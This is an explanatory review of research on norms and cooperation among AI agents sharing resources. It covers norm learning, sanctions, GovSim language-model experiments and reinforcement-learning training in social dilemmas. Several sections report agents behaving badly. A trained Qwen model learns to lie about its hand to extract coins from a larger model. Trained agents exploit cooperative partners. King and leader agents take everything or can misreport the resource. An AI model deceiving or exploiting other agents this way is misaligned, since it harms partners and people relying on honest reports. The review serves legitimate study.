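| Stop | 3 | 1 |
| Go | 3.5 | 0 |

Suppose both drivers see red a fifth of the time. The rest of the time one sees red and the other green, and each driver is equally likely to get the green. A driver who sees green knows that the other has red, so going gives a reward of 3.5 and stopping gives 3. For a driver who sees red, there is a one in three chance that the other also has red, so stopping gives 1.67 on average and going gives 1.17. Each driver therefore does best by obeying the lights if the other does, which game theorists call a correlated equilibrium. It gives each driver 2.4 on average. Without lights, the best equilibrium where both drivers follow the same policy gives slightly less, 2.33.

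The opposite convention, to go on red and stop on green, gives only 1.8, because both drivers go whenever both see red. But it can still persist, because a driver who obeys the lights when everyone else reverses them gets 1.4.

Puelma Touzel models drivers who meet at random, compare payoffs and copy whichever norm earns more. When both drivers often see red, almost any starting mixture of norms leads the population to obey the lights. When this is rare, a considerable share of starting mixtures leads to the reverse convention. Imitation therefore tends to select the better norm but does not guarantee it. The model covers only pairs of players whose choices do not affect later rounds, so it does not show which norms would survive among agents that share a lake.

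### Learning rules from conduct

The fishers in the signal experiment developed their conventions together, but a newcomer to an established group has to work out which rules the others already follow. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) add to a Markov game a list of possible norms and each agent's beliefs about which ones the group follows, and call the result a norm-augmented Markov game. Each norm classifies what an agent has done as compliance or violation. Prohibitions rule out an action with a certain effect, such as moving onto apples in another agent's territory. Obligations have a trigger, a goal and a deadline, as when a cleaner who finds the river more than 30 per cent polluted must clean it within 20 steps.

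The learner assumes that the others pursue their own interests but share a set of norms. Behaviour that goes against an agent's interests is therefore evidence of a norm, and the learner updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

P(norm | conduct) ∝ P(conduct | norm) × P(norm)

Suppose a newcomer to the lake thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of a 10-ton limit. It expects a boat to stop at 10 tons nine times in ten if the limit exists, and one time in ten otherwise. When it sees a boat stop at 10 tons, its belief rises to 32 per cent. A second such boat raises it to 81 per cent and a third to 97 per cent. If the next boat carried on past 10 tons, the belief would fall back to 81 per cent. In the actual model, the learner gets these likelihoods by planning. It calculates how valuable each action would be to the other agent with and without the norm, and assumes that agents choose more valuable actions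 more often.

Each agent also has a built-in cost for violations, which gives it a reason to obey:

new reward = own reward − Σ P(norm) × cost of violating it

where the sum runs over the norms that an action violates. The agent plans ahead to collect apples while avoiding prohibited effects. When an obligation takes effect, the agent switches to planning how to fulfil it. The experimenters set the cost of violations high enough for learners to comply.

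### What the learners picked up

One simulation combined an orchard, a polluted river and territories. Three experienced agents followed five norms, and a newcomer had to identify them among 68 candidate norms. It learned most of them within 300 steps, whereas earlier agents that learned norms by ordinary trial and error needed millions of steps. The newcomer was poor at learning that the farmer had a duty to compensate the cleaner with apples. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to hand them over and often failed, so the newcomer tended to conclude that no such duty existed.

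The newcomer also accepted many norms that nobody was following. By the end it had found 83 per cent of the real norms, but only 32 per cent of the norms it accepted were real. Some of the false ones overlapped with real ones, while others came from coincidence. For example, the cleaner kept the river from becoming very dirty, so the newcomer inferred that moving was forbidden when pollution exceeded 55 per cent.

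When the experienced agents followed the five norms, the group's total reward kept rising and few fields became barren, whereas barren fields spread quickly without norms. Most of the benefit came from the duty to clean the river. Rules against picking apples where few were left had little effect, perhaps because saving apples also meant eating fewer. These results show that good norms can help a group, but the experimenters had chosen the norms and given them to the experienced agents.

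Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also tested whether norms outlast the agents that follow them. Each of the six agents had a limited lifespan and, when it died, was replaced by a newcomer with no particular beliefs about norms. The limit on how many apples an agent could eat survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, because everyone followed it and newcomers could watch the other five. Obligations died out even when agents lived for 600 steps. Each obligation applied to a single role, so a new cleaner could learn from only one other cleaner. The agents also reconsidered every ten steps which uncertain norms to follow, and often abandoned an obligation partway through. When agents share a resource, a rule that everyone visibly follows may therefore be easier to maintain than an obligation that applies to only a few.

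### Sanctions and silly rules

Only designers who control the agents can give them large built-in penalties. Otherwise the group has to motivate its members, usually through sanctions, which also show newcomers that a norm exists. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast their method with the work of Vinitsky and colleagues (2023), whose agents learn norms from public sanctions and learn to punish in line with public signals. Learning this way takes far more experience than Bayesian inference, but it does not require a list of candidate rules.

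In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement and compliance behaviors*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) studied how agents learn to punish. Groups of eight agents gathered 24 kinds of berry, each worth 4 points. One kind was poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent ate it, every later berry was worth only 1 point to that agent. The researchers compared three sets of rules. The first had no taboos. In the second, the poisonous berry was taboo, and an agent that ate it appeared in a different colour to the others, who could then punish it. The third added a taboo on a harmless kind of berry, which was the "silly rule".

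Agents without a taboo never learned to avoid the poisonous berries, because the harm came too long after they ate them. With a taboo, punishment followed soon after the offence. The agents first stopped punishing the innocent, then got better at punishing offenders, and finally ate fewer forbidden berries.

Adding the silly rule made agents better at avoiding the poisonous berry. Agents with two taboos committed more offences early in training, which gave them more practice at punishing, and they later ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with one taboo. Their punishment also stayed accurate, whereas some groups with one taboo relapsed into punishing the innocent. But the silly rule raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training, because its disadvantages later offset the benefit. It tended to help more when it was harder to learn from experience which berry was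 poisonous, either because there were more kinds of berry or because the poison took longer to act.

The researchers supplied the taboos, the change of colour and a reward for punishing offenders. The experiment therefore shows how agents learn to enforce a rule when they are rewarded for it, but not where rules come from.

### Who pays for enforcement

Punishment creates a second dilemma, because the punisher bears the loss while everyone benefits from better behaviour. On the lake, when one fisher takes 20 tons instead of 10, each of the other four loses 4 tons. If a victim must give up 5 tons to deter this, no single victim gains by doing it and each would prefer that another did, even though the four together would save 16 tons.

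Köster and colleagues avoided this dilemma by rewarding the punisher. An agent lost 20 points for firing the beam but gained 35 for hitting an offender, so it came out 15 ahead. The offender lost 35 points, which in effect went to the punisher, so the group ended up 20 points worse off. Hitting an innocent agent earned nothing and left the group 55 points worse off. By contrast, the envious agents in Hughes and colleagues' orchard fined overusers at their own expense.

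Agents can enforce a norm with less loss to themselves if they stop helping those who break it. *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability* (Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos, 2026) models a population of 100 agents in which one agent at a time can give up 1 point so that another gains 10. The others watch and give the donor a good or bad reputation, and some agents help only those with a good reputation.

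How much an agent loses through enforcement now depends on how observers judge a refusal. Under a norm called image scoring, helping is always good and refusing is always bad, so an agent that refuses to help a known defector gets a bad reputation and may lose help worth 10. Under stern judging, refusing someone with a bad reputation is good and helping them is bad, so an agent can refuse without damaging its own reputation. It also keeps what it would have given up by helping.

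Pires and colleagues also trained a separate agent to choose among 16 such norms. At each step, this norm-setter observed a sample of interactions and picked the norm the whole population would use next. Its reward was the rate of cooperation. It had to infer from behaviour alone how many agents were cooperators, defectors or conditional helpers, and it generally did better with larger samples. It could sustain cooperation from only a narrow range of starting populations when it saw one interaction per step, but from a much wider range when it saw 1,000. Populations made up mostly of unconditional cooperators and defectors tended towards defection regardless, probably because reputations have no effect where few agents act on them.

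These results are preliminary, and the model assumes that the population immediately adopts whatever norm the norm-setter chooses. A regulator on a real lake would have to persuade or compel people to change how they judge one another. Somebody also has to run the norm-setter and decide what it should reward, so the question of enforcement costs arises again for the norm-setter itself.

### How harmful norms persist

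Agents can learn and enforce norms in all of these ways whether or not the norms are good. In the berry experiment, an agent earned the same 15 points for enforcing the silly taboo as for enforcing the useful one, and agents that did not understand the poison could not tell the two apart. The same reward could sustain a taboo on the most nutritious berry, since an agent gains far less from eating a berry than the 35 points it loses when punished.

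Agents can develop shared norms without sanctions. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan started three agents without any established norms, the agents agreed on a set of rules just by watching one another and tentatively complying. Many of the rules served no purpose, but the agents kept to them because each had a built-in penalty for violating whatever it believed to be a norm. The norms could also assign duties by appearance, which is how the cleaners learned to clean. A newcomer would have used the same process to learn that agents of a certain colour may not eat.

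An agent can also preserve a norm that people have given up. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* discusses robots that learn norms from texts such as children's stories. Even stories from ten years ago may reflect ideas about parenting that have since gone out of fashion, and a robot that cannot discard those ideas quickly may help to preserve them.

As a safeguard, agents could test an inherited rule with the Kantian question, comparing what happens if everyone follows the rule with what happens if nobody does. On the lake, this test would keep a 10-ton limit and reject a rule that everyone must take 20 tons. However, the test works only if the agent can predict the consequences. Köster and colleagues give the example of Latin American communities that traditionally add ash to the pot when they cook maize. Most people who do this cannot say why, but the ash helps the body absorb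 niacin and so prevents pellagra, a potentially fatal disease. An agent that dropped every rule whose purpose it could not find would drop this one, along with the taboo on the poisonous berry.

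## Language models sharing a resource without further training

The learners in the simulations started with only the knowledge of lakes and norms that the experimenters built in. A language model has already been trained on a vast amount of human text, some of it about fairness, promises and overfishing, and its developers have usually trained it further to be helpful and avoid harm. Researchers can therefore describe a lake to it in words and ask how many tons of fish it will catch.

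In these experiments, no algorithm updates the model after a good or bad month or applies a discount factor. The model adapts only by reading notes on earlier months, and its goal depends on its instructions and previous training. The collapse of a lake's fish stock is therefore evidence about how a model pursues a goal given in its instructions, and only indirectly about reward maximisation.

### GovSim

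In GovSim, Piatti and colleagues ran all five fishers on the same language model. After each month's fishing, the agents learn what everyone caught and can talk to each other. The instructions explain the rules without encouraging either cooperation or greed. Two other scenarios have the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds share 100 hectares of grass, and each sheep eats a hectare a month. In the other, factory owners share a river, and each pallet of goods produced pollutes 1 per cent of it. Each model played every scenario five times.

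| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months | Average gain per agent (maximum 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 | 59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 6.6 | 62 |
| Qwen 110B | 20% | 4.5 | 36 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 | 32 |
| Eight other models | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 | 20 to 24 |

The eight lowest-ranked models usually exhausted the resource in the first month, as the self-interested Q-learners did. GPT-4o did best but still exhausted the resource in 7 of its 15 runs.

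Conversation helped limit overuse, which rose by 22 per cent when the researchers stopped four of the better models from talking. The agents mostly negotiated limits and shared information, and only about 1 per cent of what they said was excuses or punishment. They relied far more on agreement than on sanctions, which left them vulnerable. In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a fifth joined, instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted 12 months fell from 53 to 33 per cent, and the average gain fell from 66 to 35. In at least one run, though, the four persuaded the newcomer to take less.

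### The universalisation sentence

Drawing on the research on universalisation, Piatti and colleagues then added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the resource would shrink the next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. On average, the resource lasted 4 months longer and each agent gained 29 more units. That gain is 24 per cent of the 120-unit maximum per agent, so efficiency, the total harvest as a share of the maximum, rose by 24 percentage points.

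The sentence draws attention to what happens if everyone acts alike, but it also gives the agent the sustainable limit, which the simulation recalculates every month. A model that could not calculate the limit itself would benefit from the number alone. To separate the two effects, researchers could give some agents only the number and others only the question "What if everybody does that?"

When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a harvest outside the group simulation, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30 per cent of the time. Scores on this test accounted for 92 per cent of the variation between models in how long the resource lasted in the simulation. The researchers conclude that most models failed because they could not foresee the long-term effects of taking too much. However, more capable models tend to do better on most tests, so the correlation cannot show that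 this skill made the difference.

### Newer models and other prompts

*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran GovSim without conversation, using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a much newer model. With a standard prompt that tells each agent to choose the most useful action, the resource lasted only 3.2 months on average. Fish lasted 5.6 months and clean water 1.4, although the arithmetic is the same. Piatti and colleagues had also found fish the easiest case, perhaps because the agents have only one quantity to track.

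Changing the prompt made a bigger difference. Asking agents to predict what the others would do raised the average only to 3.9 months, and asking them to infer the others' intentions as well lowered it to 2.0. Yuan and colleagues explain that an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. Their own prompt has each agent work out from the shared situation how the group should divide the task, then do its own part. With this prompt, the resource lasted 10.2 months.

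Like the universalisation sentence, the new prompt contains part of the answer, because it describes the case where whatever one agent takes is no longer available to the rest. When the researchers removed a different part of the prompt, which has agents check whether the work is already divided, the average fell to 7.0 months, and the agents divided the whole stock among themselves instead of only the amount that could regrow. Kant-Q kept the stock in Bharadwaj and colleagues' version of the lake from collapsing for all 12 months, but only after a million steps of training with shared exploration.

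Some newer results look much better. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four agents share a pool of $120 that doubles each round up to that limit. Five of the six models in the main comparison, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o, kept the pool from collapsing for 12 rounds in all five runs. But GPT-4o had managed this in only about half of its GovSim runs, so Borah's game is probably easier. In GovSim, fish bring no income until an agent catches them, whereas in Borah's game each agent also earns a quarter of whatever stays in the pool. An agent that takes $3 gains 1 point but immediately loses 0.75 points, so the temptation to take more is small.

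Each game requires many model calls, and several of the 2026 studies use small, inexpensive models. Little is known about how the largest current models would do.

### Hiding the payoff rule

Models' training data may also include games like these, so they could repeat a textbook answer without working it out. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2026), Gupta, Zhong and colleagues therefore withheld the rule that links actions to payoffs. Their agents choose how much effort to put into fishing and have to discover the consequences. Every agent must consume a fixed amount each round, and a run ends when no fish are left or an agent starves. Agents can give up some of their own payoff to punish others, see how some of the others are doing and imitate them, and propose and vote on a norm in ordinary language. Some groups start with altruistic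 beliefs, such as that the lake should be preserved for future generations, and others with selfish ones.

The hidden rule makes it harder to recall an answer, but a model can still recognise a story about overfishing.

When fish grew back quickly, groups of smaller models that started with altruistic beliefs sometimes caught too little and starved. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 settled on cautious norms and lasted about 30 rounds, whatever beliefs they started with. DeepSeek-R1 adjusted its norms more readily and often reached the limit of 50 rounds. When fish grew back slowly, the larger models lasted longer if they started out altruistic, while the smaller ones failed early either way.

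With three of the models, Gupta and colleagues also removed voting, imitation or both:

| Available to the agents | Average rounds |
|---|---|
| Voting and imitation | about 23 |
| Voting only | 27 |
| Imitation only | 18 |
| Neither | 16 |

The first figure is calculated from the published averages for the other three versions and for all runs together. A shared norm helped, while imitation may have hurt when agents copied whoever had recently caught the most. GPT-4o was an exception, since it lasted only 17 rounds with voting alone and did better with both. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of punishment. The evidence that punishment helped comes from simple rule-based agents, whose fish stocks collapsed faster after the researchers turned it off.

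### Hundreds of agents

Imitation is more dangerous in large groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a model describe a strategy in words and then write it as a program, so that they did not have to call the model at every step. Some prompts asked for a strategy that served the group and others for a selfish one. The programs then played for 20 rounds without communicating, with access only to the number of players who had cooperated so far.

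The researchers simulated 512 users of such programs. After each set of games, a user could compare results with another user and adopt the other's model and type of prompt, and was more likely to do so if the other had earned more. The table gives total welfare after 2,000 generations, on a scale where 0 is the worst possible result and 100 the best:

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
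| Public good | 65 | 4 |
| Preventing a disaster | 57 | 23 |
| Common-pool resource | 91 | 15 |

In groups of 64, at least 81 per cent of users ended up with selfish prompts in every game. In groups of four, a small majority of users in the common-pool game ended up with group-minded prompts. Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups sometimes consist entirely of cooperators, who then earn enough for others to copy them. The incentives also change with group size. In the public good game, each contribution is doubled and divided equally among the group, so a player who contributes 1 gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64.

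The selfishness came from users' prompts and spread through competition between users. Real users might stay with a familiar product or care about more than their own payoff, but the simulation includes neither possibility. The programs also could not negotiate or identify who had defected. Even without selfish users, though, strategies meant to benefit the group did not always work well in large groups. When 64 such strategies from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite shared the common pool, they achieved only half of the possible welfare.

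### Laws and elected leaders

Groups of people often protect a shared resource by making rules or choosing a leader. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets GovSim agents write laws that fine members for overfishing, redistribute fish or expel someone. When the lake could feed everyone, self-government raised the share of runs in which the whole community survived by 22.5 percentage points. When the lake could not feed all five agents, self-government made no difference. The agents proposed laws that would have saved the group, some by removing members, but voted those laws down. Survival alone is a poor measure in that case, because a group that refuses to sacrifice a member has not necessarily governed itself badly.

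*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to GovSim. Four of the eight agents stand as candidates, with instructions that make them more or less concerned for others. In each cycle, the candidates propose policies and the other agents vote. The winner sees everyone's catch and reports on it, possibly dishonestly. Across all the models, groups with elections produced 55.4 per cent more welfare than groups without leaders, and the resource lasted 128.6 per cent longer. Compared with groups whose leader never changed, the gains were 16.7 and 35.5 per cent.

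The results for GPT-4o, with prompts that encouraged honesty, show where the benefit came from:

| Leadership | Total harvest | Cycles survived (of 6) | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 0.76 |
| Elected | 179 | 4.5 | 0.79 |
| Permanent prosocial leader | 221 | 5.8 | 0.97 |
| Permanent competitive leader | 101 | 1.1 | 0.78 |

Groups with a permanent leader who cared about the group did better on every measure than groups that held elections, while groups with a permanent competitive leader did worse than groups with no leader. Elections therefore mainly protected the groups from bad leaders. Voters strongly preferred altruistic and prosocial candidates, and competitive ones often received no votes. But the leaderless groups also had no agents instructed to care about others. A fairer test of leadership would include such agents in every group and vary only whether one of them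 leads.

### Bosses and kings

In Borah's unequal games, three agents take money first and a fourth then chooses, knowing what they took. The fourth is either a "boss", who can take up to $30 like everyone else, or a "king", who can take everything that is left. Across eleven models, the share of runs that lasted 12 rounds was 35 per cent lower than in the equal game with a boss, 73 per cent lower with a king, and 87 per cent lower with a king who could also lie about the size of the pool. All of GPT-5's runs lasted 12 rounds with a boss, but none did with a king. All of GPT-4o's runs lasted 12 rounds with an honest king, but only three in five did when the king could lie.

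Pursuing a higher total payoff does not explain these collapses well, because a king can earn more over the game by leaving money in the pool. Suppose the three subordinates take $15 each from a full pool. A king who also takes $15 gets 5 points for that and 15 for the $60 left in the pool. The pool then refills, so the king can earn 20 points a round, or 240 over 12 rounds. A king who takes the remaining $75 at once earns 25 points and then nothing. GPT-4o-mini's kings took an average of 96 per cent of what was left, and the pool collapsed in the first round.

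In Borah's separate tests, GPT-4o-mini always identified a sustainable amount, and all six models in the main comparison usually answered that restraint yields more over several rounds. But the models didn't act on these answers in the game. Piatti and colleagues' explanation for earlier models was that they could not foresee the consequences, which doesn't seem to fit these models as well.

The results are harder to interpret because each prompt includes the number of rounds remaining. In the runs that survived, GPT-4o and o3 kings took little at first and a large share in the last round, when the pool had no further use. Without a known end, the same agents might have kept holding back, or taken large shares earlier because they did not know which round would be the last.

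### Selfish or short-sighted?

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) directly compares how models behave with how patient, self-interested agents would behave. In the simulation, four households generate electricity by day and need more at night than they have left. They can store energy, cut their use, contribute to a shared reserve or draw on it, but they cannot communicate. The prompt tells each agent to maintain its own supply for as long as the run lasts, and warns that heavy use can reduce the reserve's future capacity. It does not say that the run ends after 24 rounds.

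The reserve refills fastest when it is half full. If that was enough to meet demand, the models kept the reserve healthy. When demand was higher, all of them overused it. The table shows how far the reserve was below the half-full level on average, as a fraction of that level:

| | Demand 10% above maximum refill | Demand 20% above |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.24 | 0.46 |
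| Grok 4.3 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Self-interested benchmark, γ = 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Self-interested benchmark, γ = 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Social planner, γ = 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

The social planner chooses one policy for all four households to maximise their combined service. In the self-interested benchmark, each household maximises only its own service, and the researchers looked for an approximate equilibrium. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, both benchmarks preserved the reserve, so even agents with no concern for others could avoid depleting it. The language models behaved more like self-interested agents with a lower discount factor. At the higher level of demand, they nearly emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs, and most of the resulting shortages fell on those same agents in the second half of the run.

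This is good evidence that selfishness is not the whole explanation, but it does not establish that the models gave too little weight to the future. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that poor planning, a partial understanding of how the reserve refills and failed coordination could all produce the same pattern. The benchmark calculations also had an advantage, since they could search through many policies using the exact rules, while each model chose after seeing only the current situation. Researchers could distinguish impatience from misunderstanding by showing the agents a forecast of the reserve under each choice. Impatient agents would still drain the reserve, while agents that had only misunderstood how it refills should stop.

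### Does more reasoning make models less cooperative?

Some research suggests that more reasoning can make models less cooperative, so bad planning may not explain why they overuse a shared resource. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) studied public goods games in which players could pay to punish one another. According to Borah's summary, models built for reasoning more often refused to pay for punishment and relied on others' contributions, which lowered both their own payoffs and the group's. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) also connects deliberation with greed, as its title suggests.

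However, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, outlasted every other model in Gupta and colleagues' lake when fish grew back quickly. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, Li, Jia and Zhao (2025) distributed 225 agents over nine neighbourhoods, all of which the agents liked best when half full. Agents minded slight crowding less than slight emptiness, so they could gain by moving somewhere fuller even when this lowered the group's total satisfaction. The reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini put their own satisfaction first, as did Qwen2.5-7B, which is not a reasoning model. Two other reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, favoured the group, as did DeepSeek's model without extended reasoning. A shared message board made the self-interested models more altruistic.

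The type of game may explain part of the disagreement. Players in a public goods game can often gain by letting others contribute, and reasoning makes that easier to notice. When the resource is renewable, reasoning can also help players see that taking less now will give them more later. Leibo and colleagues similarly found that larger networks cooperated more in one game and less in the other.

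Comparisons between different models can't settle the matter, because the models also differ in their training data and in how their developers used reinforcement learning. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran a better-controlled test by increasing the same models' reasoning effort at the highest level of scarcity. Gemini's average shortfall dropped from 0.46 to 0.10. GPT's rose from 0.39 to 0.46, which could easily be chance, and Grok's stayed at 0.58. Even then, all three models' average reserves eventually fell below the level at which they refill fastest.

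## Language models trained by reinforcement learning in social dilemmas

The models in those games did not learn from their earnings. But a company whose agent negotiates or shares a resource with other companies' agents has an obvious reason to train that agent on the results it gets. A model that starts out cooperative could then learn to stop cooperating.

### Three games for two players

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, using open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Two copies of a model played ten rounds of one of three games.

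One game is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. The researchers removed its name and called the actions A and B, so that models could not simply recall a famous game.

In Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls without talking. An item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, and both players know all the values. Each player states how many of each item it wants.

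In Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players each send one message before stating how many coins they want. Both then see the hands and the requests, so they can discover lies.

If the players ask for more coins than there are, each gets a share in proportion to their request. If both ask for all ten, each gets five, worth 50 to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, or 27.5 on average. If the player with the losing hand asks for none, the other gets all ten, worth 100, and the average is 50. Each player wins about half the time, so both gain in the long run by leaving the coins to whoever has the winning hand. In any single round, though, the player with the losing hand does better by asking for all ten.

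### Training on one's own reward

Piche and colleagues adapted GRPO, a standard language-model training method that scores each attempt against the average of similar attempts. They ran games in groups that shared the same random events, such as the hands. An agent's advantage in a round is its discounted reward from that round onwards, minus the average of that figure across the group's other games. If its discounted reward is 60 and the average in the other games is 45, its advantage is +15, and training makes everything it wrote in that round more likely. A negative advantage makes that text less likely.

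Every model family ended up playing greedily in every game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all the models started above the greedy payoff and gradually fell to it, which is the clearest case of training reducing cooperation. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly earned more than greedy players do before they turned to greedy play. The Llama and Gemma models started those games with little cooperation and low rewards, and went straight to greedy play.

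In Trust-and-Split, the agents reported their hands truthfully to each other but then each asked for all ten coins. Lying would have gained them nothing, because the partner would ask for all ten whatever message it received.

### Cooperation also falls without reward training

Developers usually train a language model in stages. The base model learns only to predict text, supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate example answers, and a further stage optimises it for preferences or rewards. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared models from seven families at all three stages. Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds and could see either the last two or the last forty rounds.

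Showing the models a longer record of past rounds lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points after supervised fine-tuning and 11 points after the last training stage. With forty rounds visible, base models chose the restrained option in a common-pool game about 65 per cent of the time, which fell to 31 per cent after fine-tuning and 23 per cent after the last stage. Most of the difference between the base and final models had therefore appeared before any reward or preference optimisation.

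It is doubtful whether the base models had a cooperative habit to lose. In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperated 53 or 54 per cent of the time regardless of how much cooperation was worth, which looks more like random choice than goodwill. The common-pool game also had no stock that could run out, since payoffs depended only on the current round. Piche and colleagues' result is better evidence about reward training because they tracked the same models through training.

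### Training on the sum of rewards

When Piche and colleagues rewarded each agent with the sum of both players' rewards, the agents learned to leave the coins to whoever valued them more. They earned 49.9 each when playing one another, almost the maximum. But when they played agents trained only on their own reward, they earned 17.5 and their opponents earned 50.6.

Some of this exploitation follows from the reward. When the greedy partner has the winning hand, giving it all ten coins produces a total of 100, while splitting them produces 55. An agent rewarded for the total therefore gives up the coins, just as a fisher with a team reward makes up for another's overfishing. But an agent that did this only with the losing hand would still average 25. The trained cooperators earned less than that, so they must also have given up coins when they had the winning hand and each coin was worth 10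 to them.

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same weakness in small networks, which kept cooperating after a partner defected against them. Agents that train only with other cooperators also get little practice dealing with greedy partners.

### Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues' remedy is Advantage Alignment, which keeps each agent self-interested but changes how training scores its actions. In round t, ordinary training uses only the agent's own advantage, A₁(t). Advantage Alignment uses

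A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) × [ γA₁(t−1) + γ²A₁(t−2) + … ]

A₂(t) is the partner's advantage in the same round. The bracket is a sum of the agent's own past advantages, with recent rounds weighted most heavily. It is positive if the game has gone well for the agent and negative if it has gone badly. β scales the whole added term, so setting β = 0 gives ordinary training.

Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, and cooperating gives the agent an advantage of −1 and its partner +2. If the agent's advantage in the previous round was +2, the bracket is 1.8 and cooperating scores

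−1 + 0.9 × 2 × 1.8 = 2.24

If it was −2, cooperating scores −4.24. Training therefore strengthens cooperation after good treatment and weakens it after bad treatment, which leads towards tit-for-tat.

As with LOLA, a partner that is also learning then learns that it gets more reward by treating the agent well. LOLA takes too much computation for language models, whereas Advantage Alignment needs only one extra product per round. Advantage Alignment also needs the partner's rewards, but only during training. These are easy to obtain when an agent plays copies of itself but would be harder to obtain between rival companies.

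*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* proves that the added term is zero on average when the agents are at a Nash equilibrium. This keeps a good equilibrium stable, but always defecting is also an equilibrium, so the term does not move agents away from it once they reach it.

### What the aligned agents earned

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B with this method eight times per game. The table gives the average reward per round in Trust-and-Split for the agent named in each row:

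| Training | Partner trained on own reward | Partner trained on summed rewards | Partner trained with Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| Summed rewards | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

The aligned agents earned a little less than greedy opponents, 26.2 to 30.0. They also exploited unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 to the cooperators' 37.1, so the method does not teach concern for the partner. Results in Split No-Comm were similar. Aligned agents earned 109.8 with one another, about 86 per cent of the maximum, while two greedy players earned 82.5 each. Against a greedy player, aligned agents earned 82.0 to their opponent's 86.5.

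We can also read the table as a game between owners who choose how to train their agents. If they can choose only between own-reward (greedy) training and Advantage Alignment, they face a Stag Hunt, in which each does best by matching the other's choice and both do better if both choose Advantage Alignment than if neither does. Choosing Advantage Alignment carries little risk, because an aligned agent that meets a greedy one earns only 1.3 less than a greedy agent would in its place. On these averages, Advantage Alignment is the better choice once more than about one partner in ten uses it.

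That calculation assumes that aligned agents from different owners cooperate as well as copies do. But in these tests, each aligned agent played only against copies of itself, and two agents from separate training runs might have learned conventions that don't match.

Prompting did not work as well as training. An untrained model told to play tit-for-tat did so in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not cooperate reliably in the other two games.

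### Learners that look for a weakness

An agent that trains against its partner is a harder opponent than a greedy agent with fixed habits. Piche and colleagues therefore trained a Qwen model to maximise its own reward against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps in Trust-and-Split, the Qwen model began to earn more than GPT-OSS-120B, and the gap kept growing.

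This time the learner lied when lying increased its reward. When it held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, it said that scissors beat rock, so it valued the coins more and its partner should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B used its reasoning for arithmetic and accepted. A single run against GPT-5 nano produced the same result after about 150 steps. Both partners used little reasoning, so the tests don't show whether more reasoning would have protected them.

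A new learner trained against a frozen aligned agent found no such weakness and learned to cooperate, because that brought it the most reward. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* also describes models that steered a learning partner towards cooperation, in a Stag Hunt and a modified Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Which parts mattered, and where the method failed

In half of the training games, the partner was an earlier version of the agent instead of the current one. Piche and colleagues removed this and two other parts of the method in turn, with three training runs for each version. The table shows the average reward when agents played themselves:

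| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No earlier versions as partners | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No comparison within groups of games | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No alignment term (β = 0) | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Without the alignment term, the agents became greedy in every run, even when their partners were earlier versions of themselves. But the small networks of Weis and colleagues learned to cooperate without such a term when half of their games were against random fixed policies. Earlier versions of one agent vary much less than random policies do. Training a language model against random policies as well would show whether more varied partners can replace the alignment term.

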